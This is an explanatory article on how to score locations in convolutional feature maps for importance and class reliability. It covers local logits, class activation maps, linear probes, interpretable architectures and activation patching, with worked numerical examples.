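# Scoring the spatial locations of convolutional feature maps for importance and class reliability

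## What does it mean to score a location inside a convolutional network?

A convolutional neural network is a program that processes images by applying the same small sets of learned weights at every position. An image classifier of this kind takes a photograph and returns a score for each class on a fixed list, such as "tabby cat" or "school bus". On the way from the photograph to the scores, the network computes a series of intermediate grids, and each cell of a grid holds a list of numbers describing part of the image. Researchers score these cells, or locations, to find out which parts of a picture a classification depends on, and whether those parts count toward the right class. Li, Wang and Zhang (2021), in *Visualizing the Emergence of Intermediate Visual Patterns in DNNs*, proposed judging each location in two ways at once, by its importance and by its reliability. (DNN stands for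 deep neural network, a network with many layers.)

### From a photograph to a class

*A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (Wan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) splits a classifier into a backbone, which turns the image into features, and a head, which turns the features into class scores. Nearly all the layers belong to the backbone. Li and colleagues ran many of their experiments on VGG-16, one of the networks introduced in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014). It is old but simple enough to follow by hand.

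Suppose the input is a photograph of a cat in front of a wall, 224 pixels high and 224 wide. Every pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so the network starts with 3 × 224 × 224 numbers. The first convolutional layer has 64 filters. Each filter is a window of 3 × 3 pixels with one weight for each colour at each pixel, or 27 weights. The network lays the window over part of the image, multiplies the 27 values under it by the matching weights, adds up the products and a constant, and sets the result to zero if it is negative. Then it moves the window by one pixel and repeats the calculation. Each filter produces a 224 × 224 grid of responses, called a channel, so the layer produces 64 channels. The next layer does the same with these 64 channels in place of the three colours.

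VGG-16 also shrinks the grid at five points. It divides each channel into blocks of 2 × 2 cells and keeps only the largest value in each block, a step called max-pooling. The first four of these steps reduce the side of the grid from 224 to 112, 56, 28 and then 14, while the number of channels grows from 64 to 512. The last three convolutional layers work on this 14 × 14 grid.

The output of a convolutional layer for one image is a feature map. It records both how strong the responses are and where they occur, as *Spatial Pyramid Pooling in Deep Convolutional Networks for Visual Recognition* (2014) points out. Its size is K × H × W, for K channels, H rows and W columns, which is 512 × 14 × 14 for VGG-16's last convolutional block. Each channel holds the responses to one learned pattern across the whole image. A location is one of the 196 cells in the 14 × 14 grid, and its feature vector,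 which Li and colleagues call a regional feature, is the list of all 512 channels' values at that cell.

The head then uses the feature maps to classify the image. VGG-16 pools once more, down to 7 × 7 locations, and passes the 25,088 numbers through three fully connected layers, in which every output depends on every input. The last layer has 1,000 outputs, one for each class in the contest version of ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs VGG-16 was trained on. These outputs, called logits, are raw scores that can take any value, including negative ones.

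ResNet-50, a later and deeper network, has a much shorter head. *Identification of Star Clusters in M31 from PAndAS Images* (2025), an astronomy paper that put the network to work on images of the Andromeda galaxy, lists the sizes: the backbone ends in a feature map of 2,048 channels and 7 × 7 locations, the network averages the 49 feature vectors into one, and a single fully connected layer turns that vector into 1,000 logits. The averaging step is global average pooling. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, wrote the logit of class c under this kind of head as

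S_c = Σ_k w_k^c F_k

where F_k is the pooled value of channel k and w_k^c is the learned weight that connects channel k to class c. (They left out the added constant, which made little or no difference to accuracy.) Nothing in the pooled values shows which location a response came from. Anyone who wants to score locations must therefore work with the feature map as it stands before the pooling.

A last step, the softmax, converts logits into probabilities:

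P_c = exp(S_c) / Σ_j exp(S_j)

The sum runs over all classes, so the probabilities add up to one. They depend only on the differences between logits, so adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change them. If one class's logit is one higher than another's, the first class is about 2.7 times as probable. A class can also become less probable while its own logit stays the same, because another class's logit has risen.

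### How much of the image lies behind one location

*Do Convnets Learn Correspondence?* (2014) defines a unit's receptive field as the set of input pixels that have a path to it through the network. In the first layer of VGG-16, this is the filter's 3 × 3 window. The receptive field grows with depth because a window in the second layer covers nine cells, each of which depends on nine pixels. Simonyan and Zisserman give a receptive field of 5 × 5 pixels for two stacked 3 × 3 layers and 7 × 7 for three. Pooling speeds up this growth, and by VGG-16's last convolutional layer the receptive field is 196 × 196 pixels, most of the photograph.

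Moving one step across the 14 × 14 grid shifts the receptive field by only 16 pixels, so neighbouring locations draw on almost the same part of the image. *Do Convnets Learn Correspondence?* nevertheless associates each feature vector with a 16-pixel-wide patch at the centre of its receptive field. Most visualisations of location scores follow a similar convention and lay the grid over the image, with one tile per location. Phrases such as "the location on the cat's head" only make sense under this convention. Whether features in deep layers actually correspond to these patches is a separate question.

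### Importance and reliability

A location's importance is how much it affects the classifier's output, in any direction, and its reliability is whether its feature vector favours the correct class over the others. Li and colleagues describe importance as having a significant impact on the classification, and reliability as whether the feature pushes the result toward the true category "without significant bias".

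How strongly a location responds is a poor guide to its importance. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) compared the activations inside ResNet-50 with their contributions to the output, calculated in several ways. The contributions were consistently sparser across the image than the activations, so a location can have large activations and still contribute very little to the output.

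A location can have either importance or reliability without the other. Li and colleagues introduce their method with the kind of image that shows a cat in front of a wall, where the feature at the cat's head comes to identify the class. The locations on the head are both important and reliable if removing the information there sharply lowers the logit for "cat" and the feature vectors there favour "cat".

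A location can be important but misleading, as in the Waterbirds dataset, which pairs kinds of birds with backgrounds of land or water. A network trained on these pairs can learn to treat water as evidence for a water bird. If the network is then given an image of a land bird in front of a lake, the locations on the lake may push the output strongly toward the wrong class. Wang and Lu (2026) report the effect on accuracy in *Inference Dynamics*. Averaged over a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer (a type of network that works on image patches), ordinary training gave 96.8% accuracy on Waterbirds as a whole, but only 75.8% on the worst combination of bird and background. An importance score alone would mark the lake as important without indicating whether it helps or harms the classification.

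A location can also be typical of the right class but have hardly any effect. *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (Karjauv, 2026) discusses photographs labelled "garden spider" that also show a web, leaves and background texture. Suppose a small spider fills just one of the 49 locations in ResNet-50's last feature map, and that the feature vector there would, alone, put "garden spider" ten points ahead of the next class. After averaging, that location contributes only about 0.2 of a point to the lead in the final logits, which the other 48 locations can easily outweigh. The feature vector is reliable but has low importance. Wang and Lu describe the same combination in the middle of the network, where a visual cue can remain detectable near its original location after that location is no longer enough to control the decision, because earlier layers have already spread the cue's influence to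 other locations.

The bare wall behind the cat is neither important nor reliable, but its locations may still favour a class. Karjauv notes that standard classifiers have no class for "background", so the head has to assign even an empty patch of image to one of its listed classes. A direction computed from the wall's locations may therefore be close to arbitrary, and without an importance score beside it, the reader has little indication that it can be ignored.

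Combining the two scores into one signed number would lose information. Suppose the number measured how far a location raises or lowers the logit of the correct class, with its sign giving reliability and its size giving importance. It would be near zero for both the bare wall and the small spider, which are very different findings about the network. It could also miss evidence for rival classes. Zhou and colleagues show a photograph with the true label "dome" in which the evidence for "dome" comes from the round upper part of the building and the evidence for "palace" from the flat lower part. Suppose these were the only two classes, with logits of 4 and 3, which gives "dome" a probability of 73%. If the lower locations now raise the "palace" logit by two points and leave the "dome" logit unchanged, the probability of "dome" falls to 27%, but a signed score for the "dome" logit would be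 zero at those locations. Scoring the gap between the correct class and its strongest rival fixes this case, but the wall and the spider would still have similar scores.

### Where the true label comes in

An analyst can measure a location's importance without knowing the image's correct class. Wang and Lu track the logit of the class the network predicts for the original image, whether or not that prediction is correct, and Li and colleagues fit their importance weights to the network's own outputs. Reliability depends on the correct class, so measuring it requires a label. For an unlabelled image, an analyst can still work out which class each location favours and how strongly, but not whether any location is reliable.

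The label also limits what "reliable" can mean. ImageNet gives each photograph only one label. In Karjauv's spider example, the locations on the web push the output toward "spider web", so they count as pointing the wrong way when the label is "garden spider", even though the photograph does contain a web. The opposite problem, a good score for a poor cue, is probably more serious. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) contrasts the body of a car, a sound cue for the class "car", with a highway in the background, which merely tends to occur in the same photographs. In a picture of a car on a highway, the road may well push the output toward "car", so its locations would get a good reliability score. The same road with no car on it could also push the output toward "car", and its locations would then get a bad score. Reliability in this sense describes a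 location in one labelled image, and a good score does not show that the cue is a sensible one to use.

### Three ways to obtain the scores

Location scores are closely related to the better-known saliency maps and attribution maps. A saliency map is a heatmap over the input image that shows how sensitive the output is to each pixel or region. An attribution map assigns each pixel or region a share of the output, which is usually the score of one chosen class.

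The most direct way to score a location is to classify its feature vector on its own. Karjauv applies the head of a trained classifier to the feature vector at each location separately, before any averaging, which gives a full set of class scores for every cell of the grid. When the true label is known, the scores show whether a location favours the correct class. Computing them requires a single run of the network and no retraining.

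Another approach is to alter the location and measure how the output changes. Wang and Lu run the network on an image and on a copy with some cue, such as the background, removed. At a chosen layer, they replace the feature vectors at the cue's locations with those from the second run, then run the remaining layers and record how much the logit of the predicted class changes. This change measures importance, and it depends on the replacement vectors.

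Li and colleagues score locations without altering anything in the network. They fit a simpler model, built from the individual feature vectors, until it reproduces how similar the network's outputs are for different images. The weight this model gives each location is that location's importance. A second fitted component places the same locations relative to the classes, and their reliability is derived from that placement. Wan and colleagues sort explanation methods by their causal assumptions. Under their scheme, reading and fitting would both count as association, because they use what the network already computes, while replacing feature vectors is an intervention.

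## Which class does each location favour?

ResNet-50's head normally receives the average of all 49 feature vectors, but it can also take a single location's feature vector. It then outputs 1,000 logits, called the location's local logits. The location favours the class with the highest local logit, and that logit's lead over the others shows how strong the evidence is.

### The image's logits as an average

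Write h_i for the feature vector at location i, with N locations in all. A linear head multiplies its input by a matrix of weights W and adds a constant for each class, the bias b:

f(h) = W h + b

The network applies this head once, to the average feature vector h̄ = (1/N) Σ_i h_i. Averaging first and multiplying by W afterwards gives the same result as multiplying first and averaging afterwards, and the average of N copies of b is just b. So

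f(h̄) = W · (1/N) Σ_i h_i + b = (1/N) Σ_i (W h_i + b) = (1/N) Σ_i f(h_i)

For every class, the image's logit is exactly the average of the local logits. This follows from algebra, so it holds for any weights, trained or untrained. *Keep CALM and Improve Visual Feature Attribution* (Kim, Choe and colleagues, 2021) describes the same fact as swapping the order of the linear layer and the pooling, with the linear layer becoming a 1 × 1 convolution. In ResNet-50, the swap produces a 7 × 7 grid with 1,000 class scores in each cell, and each cell contributes one forty-ninth of its scores to the image's logits.

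Class activation mapping, or CAM, is a slice of this grid. Zhou and colleagues defined the map for class c as

M_c(x, y) = Σ_k w_k^c f_k(x, y)

where f_k(x, y) is the value of channel k at column x and row y. That is the local logit of class c without its bias. They also wrote the pooling as a sum, so their map adds up to the logit, where the local logits average to it. To display a map, they enlarge it to the size of the photograph. CAM needs a class to start from and gives one map for it, while the full grid holds the maps of all the classes together.

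VGG-16 has no average pooling before its head, so Zhou and colleagues had to replace its fully connected layers with one more convolutional layer, average pooling and a linear head, then train the result further on ImageNet. Changes of this kind lowered the accuracy of most of their networks by 1 to 2 percentage points. They then drew a box around the brightest part of each map and compared it with boxes drawn by people. In 43% of validation images, none of their best network's five guesses had both the right class and a good enough box, although the network was trained without any boxes. This suggests that the maps tend to land on objects, but the test doesn't show whether they mark the evidence the network relied on, which may be a small part of the object or something next to it.

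Kim and colleagues point out another weakness of single-class maps: adding a constant to every class's map changes the CAM picture but not the probabilities. Likewise, adding five to all 1,000 local logits in only the top left corner brightens that corner on every class's map without changing the network's answer. Only the differences between classes at a location affect the prediction, so the difference between the true class's logit and a rival's is safer to read than either logit alone.

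### Four locations and three classes

Take a grid with only four locations, three classes and a bias of zero. The photograph shows a cat.

| Location | Cat | Dog | Car | Cat minus dog | Share of the final margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 3 | 0 | 6 | +1.5 |
| B | 5 | 4 | 0 | 1 | +0.25 |
| C | 1 | 6 | 0 | −5 | −1.25 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 4 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | |

The bottom row holds the image's logits. The softmax turns them into probabilities of 61% for cat, 37% for dog and 2% for car, so the network correctly classifies the image as a cat. The cat logit is half a point higher than the dog logit. The last column shows each location's cat score minus its dog score, divided by four, and these four values add up to that half point.

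Now replace the feature vector at A with zeros. With no bias, its local logits all become zero, the averages change to 1.75 for cat and 2.75 for dog, and the answer flips to dog. Zeroing C instead gives 3.75 and 2, which widens the margin from 0.5 to 1.75. Neither result requires another run of the network, since removing a location just takes its share out of the total. (If the bias were not zero, an emptied location would still contribute b/N, so even here the outcome depends a little on what "removed" means.)

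Here the grid provides both scores that Li and colleagues asked for. A is important and reliable. C is nearly as important but favours the wrong class. B favours the right class, but removing it would barely affect the network's output. D favours car, and removing it changes the probability of cat by less than half a percentage point. Colouring each location by its top class would make A and B look the same, although A contributes six times as much to the margin.

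### Local logits in trained classifiers

Karjauv checked how often local logits agree with the label in five classifiers trained on ImageNet. EfficientNet-B0, ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-B are convolutional networks, Swin-B is a transformer and MaxViT-B combines the two designs. Each network averages a 7 × 7 grid of features and passes the result to a linear head. ImageNet's validation photographs come with boxes around the labelled objects, and a location counted as foreground if its tile overlapped a box. Karjauv also ran the networks on two altered copies of each photograph, one with everything outside the boxes covered and one with the boxes covered. The figures below are percentages.

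| Network | Images classified correctly | Foreground locations with the true class on top | Images with at least one such foreground location | Images with at least one such background location | The same, with the object covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B0 | 78.4 | 44.0 | 93.7 | 55.3 | 24.6 |
| ResNet-50 | 80.3 | 33.7 | 94.3 | 34.5 | 28.7 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 83.7 | 58.3 | 94.7 | 55.2 | 34.7 |
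| Swin-B | 83.1 | 75.2 | 94.2 | 89.2 | 35.8 |
| MaxViT-B | 84.7 | 77.3 | 94.8 | 90.3 | 37.9 |

In ResNet-50, the true class scores highest at only a third of the foreground locations, yet the network classifies 80% of the images correctly. These figures are compatible partly because the boxes are rough, so some "foreground" locations contain mostly grass or sky. A location can also help the true class without ranking it first, if it scores that class above its main rival.

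The rates in the fourth column are far higher, and Karjauv takes this as a sign that classifiers recognise the object locally, though the criterion is lenient because it requires only one correct location among many. Suppose a network could narrow a photograph down to ten similar breeds of dog, and each of 20 foreground locations then picked one of the ten at random. At least one of them would be right 88% of the time. Real locations in one image agree with each other much more than that, so 88% is an exaggeration, but the example shows that the detection rate can be high even when the evidence at most locations is poor. The results of covering the background are more persuasive. Covering it changed the share of correct foreground locations by less than two points in every network, and in ResNet-50 only from 33.7% to 33.5%. The foreground locations therefore seem to get little of their information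 about the object from its surroundings.

Background locations are harder to interpret. In the transformer and the hybrid, about nine images in ten have a background location that favours the true class, but the figure falls below four in ten once the object is covered. Karjauv's explanation is that self-attention, the operation by which a transformer's locations exchange information, spreads the object's evidence over the whole grid. ResNet-50's figure falls much less, from 34.5% to 28.7%, which suggests that the scenery is often evidence for the label. In the extreme case of "basketball", 98% of the images still had a background location favouring the class in MaxViT-B after the object was covered, apparently because of the players and the court.

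Covering the object also has effects of its own. For garden spiders, hiding the spider raised ResNet-50's background figure from 33.3% to 66.7%. Karjauv followed this up by using an image generator to paint the spider out of one photograph. The locations on the web then correctly favoured "spider web". When Karjauv put the same plain patch over the spot where the spider had been, some of them switched to "garden spider", although the picture no longer contained one. This is only one photograph, but the last column of the table probably mixes real dependence on context with reactions to the patch.

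Karjauv's most striking results come from ImageNet-A, a collection of natural photographs that standard classifiers tend to get wrong. ResNet-50 classifies 7.2% of them correctly, but in 38.9% the true class ranks first at one or more grid locations. For MaxViT-B, the figures are 23.3% and 56.9%. Karjauv infers that many of the failures occur because averaging dilutes the evidence for the correct class. That may well be true, but ImageNet-A has no bounding boxes, so a correct prediction at any location counts, and the grid makes up to 49 predictions where the pooled output makes one. When ResNet-50's pooled output is allowed five predictions, it reaches 24.8%, which closes more than half of the gap. A different pooling rule also wouldn't automatically recover the misclassified images, since it would have to pick out the correct location without knowing the label.

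A test on artificial images avoids most of these problems. Karjauv generated half a million training pictures, each with three to five geometric symbols from a set of 20, and labelled each picture with one of its symbols, chosen at random. Nothing in a picture shows which symbol supplied the label, so even a network that recognises every symbol should score only about 26%, the average of 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5. A small ResNet trained from scratch scored close to that, but at 94% of the foreground locations its top class was a symbol that was there. This measure counts every foreground location, so a single correct location isn't enough for a high score. The result is good evidence that training on whole-image labels can produce accurate local logits, at least when the objects are simple and don't depend on their surroundings.

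The results are less clear for photographs, partly because the head assigns a top class to every location, even a patch of empty sky. Karjauv tried discarding locations with weak scores. One such filter had a modest benefit, reducing the share of images in which ConvNeXt-B's background favoured the true class from 55.2% to 45.4%, but it also reduced the share of correct foreground locations from 58.3% to 54.1%. No filter of this kind removes background locations with confident scores.

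The local logits are also uncalibrated. A calibrated score of 80% is right about 80% of the time. Training pushes the network's final probabilities towards calibration, but not the softmax at each location. Location A in the example above has a softmax of 99.7% for cat, but that doesn't mean that 997 in 1,000 such locations lie on cats. It is therefore safer to treat the local logits as terms in a sum than as 49 separate classifications.

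Some images have several valid labels. Karjauv compared the grids with ReaL, a set of human annotations that lists every ImageNet class shown in each validation photograph. ResNet-50's overall prediction is among the valid labels for 86.1% of the images, and the top classes across its grid cover 92.0% of the valid labels. The grid's extra guesses also raise this second figure. Still, some locations that look unreliable under the single official label correctly identify another object.

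### Nonlinear heads and earlier layers

The averaging identity needs a linear head. Suppose a head has two internal units, one that responds when ears are missing and one that responds when whiskers are missing:

cat logit = 2 − 4 · max(0, 1 − ears) − 4 · max(0, 1 − whiskers)

One location has an ear value of 2 and a whisker value of 0, and another has the reverse. Each alone gets a cat logit of −2 because it lacks one of the two features. Averaging the locations gives both features a value of 1, so the image's cat logit is +2, while the local logits average to −2. Both locations look like evidence against a cat when scored separately, even though their combined features support that class.

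Something similar seems to happen in practice. Karjauv trained ResNet-18 with a linear head and with a three-layer head, and accuracy on whole images was almost the same, at 70.5% and 71.4%. But the true class ranked first at 52.8% of foreground locations with the linear head and at only 16.3% with the deeper one. Karjauv suggests that the deeper head relies on combinations of features that exist only after pooling. An analyst who looked only at the deeper head's grid could easily conclude that the network had failed to find the object. The original VGG-16 head can't be applied to a single location's feature vector at all, because it takes all 25,088 numbers at once.

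The same difficulty affects every layer before the last. The layers between an earlier feature map and the pooling mix neighbouring locations and set negative values to zero, so the logits are no longer a sum with one term per location. The head can't be applied directly to earlier feature vectors either. Halfway through ResNet-50, for example, a feature vector has 1,024 channels, but the head's weights are for 2,048 channels with different meanings.

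One way around this is to freeze the network and train a new linear classifier for the earlier layer. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, called such classifiers probes. They placed one after each block of ResNet-50 and trained it to predict the ImageNet class. The error rate was 99% on the raw pixels, 94% after the first block, 51% after the thirteenth and 31% after the sixteenth and last. Classes become easier to separate linearly almost steadily with depth, although the training objective applies only to the network's final output.

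Those error rates describe whole layers. Alain and Bengio averaged each channel over the grid before fitting the probe, because a probe on the full grid can need gigabytes of weights and may memorise the training images. A probe fitted to these averages is itself a linear head on pooled features, so the identity holds for it, and applying it at each location gives local logits that average to the probe's overall logits. The probe is therefore a reasonable substitute for the head for judging which class a feature vector most resembles.

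In the four-location example, the locations' shares add up to the margin the network computes. A probe can't supply such shares because its local logits add up to a prediction that the network never makes. After the thirteenth block, that prediction is wrong about half the time. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes this gap between probe and model as a main limitation of the method. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also notes that a layer may hold information that later layers never use.

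A probe can also be accurate for reasons other than what the network has learned. On images of handwritten digits, Alain and Bengio found that a probe's error fell from 8% to 2% across the layers of an untrained network, because random filters followed by a cut-off at zero make digits easier to tell apart. A probe therefore needs a comparison with the same probe on an untrained network. Belinkov discusses another control, in which Hewitt and Liang retrained probes on scrambled labels and subtracted the resulting accuracy from the accuracy on the real labels. In their language experiments, linear probes scored well on this measure, but more complex probes did nearly as well on the scrambled labels as on the real ones, so their accuracy may have come from memorising.

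Even when a probe is sound, it may respond to the scene around an object. Karjauv trained linear probes on the pooled output of image encoders trained without labels, using photographs of everyday scenes with 80 kinds of object, then applied the probes at each location. With a ResNet-50 encoder, the probe gave a correct class at 59.0% of the locations on objects. But in 83.8% of the images, some location outside the object also favoured the object's class, and this still happened in 77.4% when the object was covered. A probe trained on whole images learns whatever occurs with the label, and in everyday scenes that includes a lot of background.

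### Networks built to show their evidence

Another option is to change the network so that the evidence at each location is easier to interpret. This usually lowers accuracy somewhat, and different designs solve different problems.

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, reduced how much of the image affects each location's logits. In an ordinary ResNet-50, the local logits combine exactly into the image's logits, but Yang, An and colleagues (2020), in *Localizing Interpretable Multi-scale informative Patches Derived from Media Classification Task*, put the final receptive field at 443 × 443 pixels, almost twice the width of the image. Brendel and Bethge replaced many of the network's 3 × 3 filters with 1 × 1 filters, which don't use neighbouring cells. Their BagNets have receptive fields 9, 17 or 33 pixels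 wide. A BagNet scores each small patch with a linear classifier and averages the results, so the patches' positions don't affect the image's score.

A BagNet using patches of 33 × 33 pixels ranked the right class among its top five for 87.6% of ImageNet images, and patches of 17 × 17 were enough to match AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the deep learning boom. A BagNet processes about 155 images a second, compared with 570 for ResNet-50, because it shrinks the grid less. Yang and colleagues built a related network with patches of 63, 95 and 111 pixels and no padding at the edges, so that each location corresponds to one exact square of the photograph.

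A BagNet's local logits depend only on the patch, so its mistakes are easy to trace. The network classified one photograph of a cleaver as "Granny Smith" because pieces of green cucumber looked like the edge of an apple. Its predictions of "tench", a large fish, depended heavily on fingers against a greenish background, since anglers hold the fish up for the camera. Those fingers would get a good reliability score, as would the highway behind a car.

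It is less clear how far this applies to ordinary networks. If two changes to an image are more than one patch width apart, their effects on a BagNet's logits add. Brendel and Bethge tested other networks for the same property by masking separated squares one at a time and then all together. In VGG-16, the effects nearly added for squares more than about 30 pixels apart, but deeper and more accurate networks showed stronger interactions. So a score that treats each location's contribution as separate is likely to fit older networks better than newer ones.

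Farvardin and Chapman (2026), in *End-to-end Feature Alignment*, simplified the head instead. Their network, FA-CNN, reserves about six channels of the last feature map for each class, and the class's score is the average over those channels and all locations. The feature maps therefore serve as class maps without any weighting. Farvardin and Chapman prove that these maps equal those of Grad-CAM, a gradient-based relative of CAM. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, FA-CNN reached 81.8% accuracy, against 83.4% for a ResNet-18 trained with a stronger recipe. However, FA-CNN's channels can't go below zero, so no location can lower a class's score, and the only sign that a location counts against "cat" is a high value on another class's map.

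CALM, the method that Kim and colleagues proposed in place of CAM, moves the softmax. It treats the place where the network finds its cue as an unknown, z, and gives a joint probability to each pair of class y and location z:

p(y, z | x) = p(y | x, z) · p(z | x)

Here x is the image. One branch of the network computes the first factor, the class probabilities at each location. The other computes the second, a set of positive weights over the locations that add up to one. The network's output for a class is the sum of p(y, z | x) over all locations. The first factor is close to a class reliability score, since its value for the true class shows whether the location supports that class. The second is close to an importance score, since it limits how much the location can contribute to the output for any class.

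Taking the softmax before the average changes the classifier itself. In the four-location example with equal weights, averaging the probabilities gives about 49% for cat, 37% for dog and 15% for car, where the ordinary network gave 61%, 37% and 2%. Location D causes nearly all of the rise in "car", because a one-point lead there now gives "car" a probability of 58%. CALM can learn to give such a location little weight. Kim and colleagues trained it in two ways, directly on the summed probability and by expectation-maximisation, which uses the network's current estimate of the cue's location as a training target.

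The test of the maps uses 191 pairs of bird species that differ in only one to three body parts, such as the head and the wing. The difference between the two species' maps should be largest on those parts. On a scale where 100 is perfect, CALM trained by expectation-maximisation scored 34.3, CAM 29.6 and directly trained CALM 27.3. CALM's gain over CAM is therefore modest and depends on the training method. The test also assumes that the network tells the birds apart by the parts listed in the field guide, but it might be using the branch they sit on. ImageNet accuracy fell from 74.5% to 70.4%, a fairly large drop.

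None of these designs gives exact contributions from the middle of the network. Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FaCT*, built one that does. It uses layers called B-cos layers, which have no bias and scale each response by how well the input lines up with the weights. For any given image, a stack of them amounts to a single matrix multiplication. At a chosen layer, FaCT also rewrites each feature vector as a combination of a few "concepts" from a learned dictionary of 8,192 or 16,384, with between 8 and 32 in use at a time. The logit of class c is then an exact sum over locations and concepts:

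L_c = Σ_{i,j} Σ_k w_{ijk} u_{ijk}

where u_{ijk} is the strength of concept k at row i and column j, and w_{ijk} is its weight for class c in this image. Adding up the terms for one location gives that location's contribution, and adding them up for one concept gives the concept's. Accuracy on ImageNet was less than three points below that of the same B-cos networks without the dictionary.

The concepts can explain an error that a map of locations does not. FaCT misclassified one basketball photograph as volleyball, and the maps for the two classes did not clearly show why. The breakdown by concept showed that a ball, jerseys, a person in a shirt and bare limbs all contributed to both logits, so a location on a jersey was evidence for both sports.

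Parchami-Araghi and colleagues also deleted concepts in order of their contribution, and the logits fell faster than with older ways of ranking them, so the contributions are a good guide to what matters. A contribution is not the same as the effect of a deletion, though, because the weights w_{ijk} depend on the image and change when part of it is removed. For example, in a common setting, a B-cos unit multiplies the ordinary response by the cosine of the angle between inputs and weights. With two inputs of 1 and equal weights, its output is 1.41, and each input's exact share is 0.71. Setting one input to zero lowers the output to 0.50, a drop of 0.91, which is larger than that input's share, whereas the drop and the share were equal in the four-location example.

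## What happens to the output when a location is changed?

When a linear head directly follows average pooling, an analyst can find the effect of removing a location by subtracting its contribution from the logits. This doesn't work at earlier layers, because the layers after them combine neighbouring locations in nonlinear ways. There, the analyst has to change the location's feature vector, run the rest of the network and compare the new output with the original.

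### The procedure

Take one image, one layer l and one location i.

1. Run the network on the image as usual, and store the feature map F at layer l and the final logits.
2. Copy F. In the copy, replace the feature vector at location i with some other vector, the baseline. To test a group of locations, replace all of their vectors.
3. Run the layers after l on the altered map F′.
4. Compute the change Δ = s(F) − s(F′), where s is a number read from the output, such as a logit.

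Researchers who study language models call this kind of replacement activation patching. *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* (2026), a study of models that handle both images and text, contrasts patching with probing. A probe can show that a layer holds some information, while patching tests whether the model's answer depends on that information.

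Each intervention takes another run of the later layers, so testing every location in VGG-16's last convolutional layer takes 196 runs, and testing every pair takes 19,110. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) uses attribution patching, a faster approximation that estimates the effects of many replacements from gradients, using two forward runs and one backward run. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, calls it a massive speed-up but doesn't argue that it is flawless. The estimate is exact only if the output changes linearly between the old vector and the new one.

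### What to record

The simplest outcome is the logit of the true class, but it misses any effect on rival classes, as in the photograph of the dome. The margin includes them. Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, defines it as

m = z_y − max_{c≠y} z_c

where z_y is the logit of the true class y and the second term is the highest logit among the other classes. The size of the change in m measures the location's importance and the sign gives its direction. If m falls when the vector is replaced, the location was supporting the correct class. If m rises, the location was working against it. A change near zero still can't separate the bare wall from the small spider, but their local logits can.

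The strongest rival can change when the vector is replaced. Suppose a photograph of a cat has logits of 9 for cat, 7 for dog and 6 for fox, and replacing one location's vector lowers the dog logit to 5. The dog logit has fallen by 2, but the margin rises only from 2 to 3 because fox is now the strongest rival. An analyst interested in one specific confusion can avoid this by always subtracting the same rival's logit, as *Projective Steering* does with its two candidate answers.

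Probabilities are easier to interpret, but the same change in margin can move them by very different amounts. With two classes, a fall in the margin from 6 to 4 lowers the probability of the true class from 99.8% to 98.2%, while a fall from 1 to −1 lowers it from 73% to 27%. Sharma's classifier of aircraft photographs shows the same effect. Blurring a patch associated with the Boeing 737 lowered the margin by 1.4 points on average, but the probability of the correct answer by only 0.2 percentage points. The crudest measure is whether the predicted class changes. None of the Boeing 737 predictions changed, so counting flipped predictions would have missed the effect of blurring.

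### What to put in the location's place

The result also depends on the baseline. Suppose two locations hold one number each, a and b, and the later layers compute

output = ReLU(a + b − 1)

where ReLU sets negative values to zero. With a = b = 1, the output is 1. Setting a to 0 lowers it to 0, so a appears to be worth 1. If the average value of a over the dataset is 0.5 and the analyst uses that instead, the output falls only to 0.5, and a appears to be worth half as much. Both answers are correct, but one compares a with nothing at all and the other compares it with a typical value.

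Zero is the simplest baseline. After a ReLU, a vector of zeros means that no channel responds, which a patch of a real photograph would hardly ever produce. The dataset mean has more realistic values. *Multimodal Model Diffing* replaces a model's visual inputs with a mean taken over many samples, in order to suppress the visual content but keep its overall statistics. Still, a mean vector has every channel slightly active, which may be just as unusual as having none active. Random noise destroys the information without favouring one fixed vector, but the analyst has to average over several draws, and ordinary Gaussian noise includes negative values that can't occur after a ReLU. (Noise also has a more refined use, in methods that learn how much of it each location can tolerate.)

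A vector from another photograph is realistic, but it adds evidence from that photograph. If it comes from a dog's head, the dog logit may rise, and the change in output then combines the effects of removing the cat and adding the dog. The most controlled baseline comes from a matched image, identical except that the cue is missing or different. Wang and Lu use this kind of replacement at successive layers. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) pairs images of a blue banana and a yellow one to study how models weigh visual evidence against prior knowledge. The pair isolates the effect of colour but can't show what makes the model recognise a banana, since both images contain one.

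These choices may matter less than the small example suggests. In *Causal Attribution via Activation Patching*, Izadi, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) took baseline vectors from five kinds of blank image: black, white, the dataset's mean colour, noise and blurred noise. The quality of the resulting maps hardly changed on most measures. However, they used transformers and took the vectors from complete runs on blank images, so a vector of zeros inserted into a convolutional network might not work as well. Individual maps can also change while scores averaged over many images stay the same.

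### Altered maps are unlike anything in training

The main objection to these interventions is that the later layers were trained only on feature maps computed from images, and a map with a hole in it may be unlike any of those. The output could then fall because the later layers process the unfamiliar map poorly, even if the location held nothing useful. A similar problem occurred with pixels in Karjauv's spider photograph, where a plain patch switched some locations from "spider web" to "garden spider".

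As a control, Sharma blurred a randomly chosen patch as well as the patch of interest in each image. Blurring the random patch lowered the true-class logit by 0.08 on average, while blurring the patch of interest lowered it by 0.48, so most of the larger drop can't be a general reaction to blurring. The same check works for feature vectors. If replacing arbitrary locations has nearly as much effect as replacing the important ones, the score mostly reflects the disturbance caused by the replacement.

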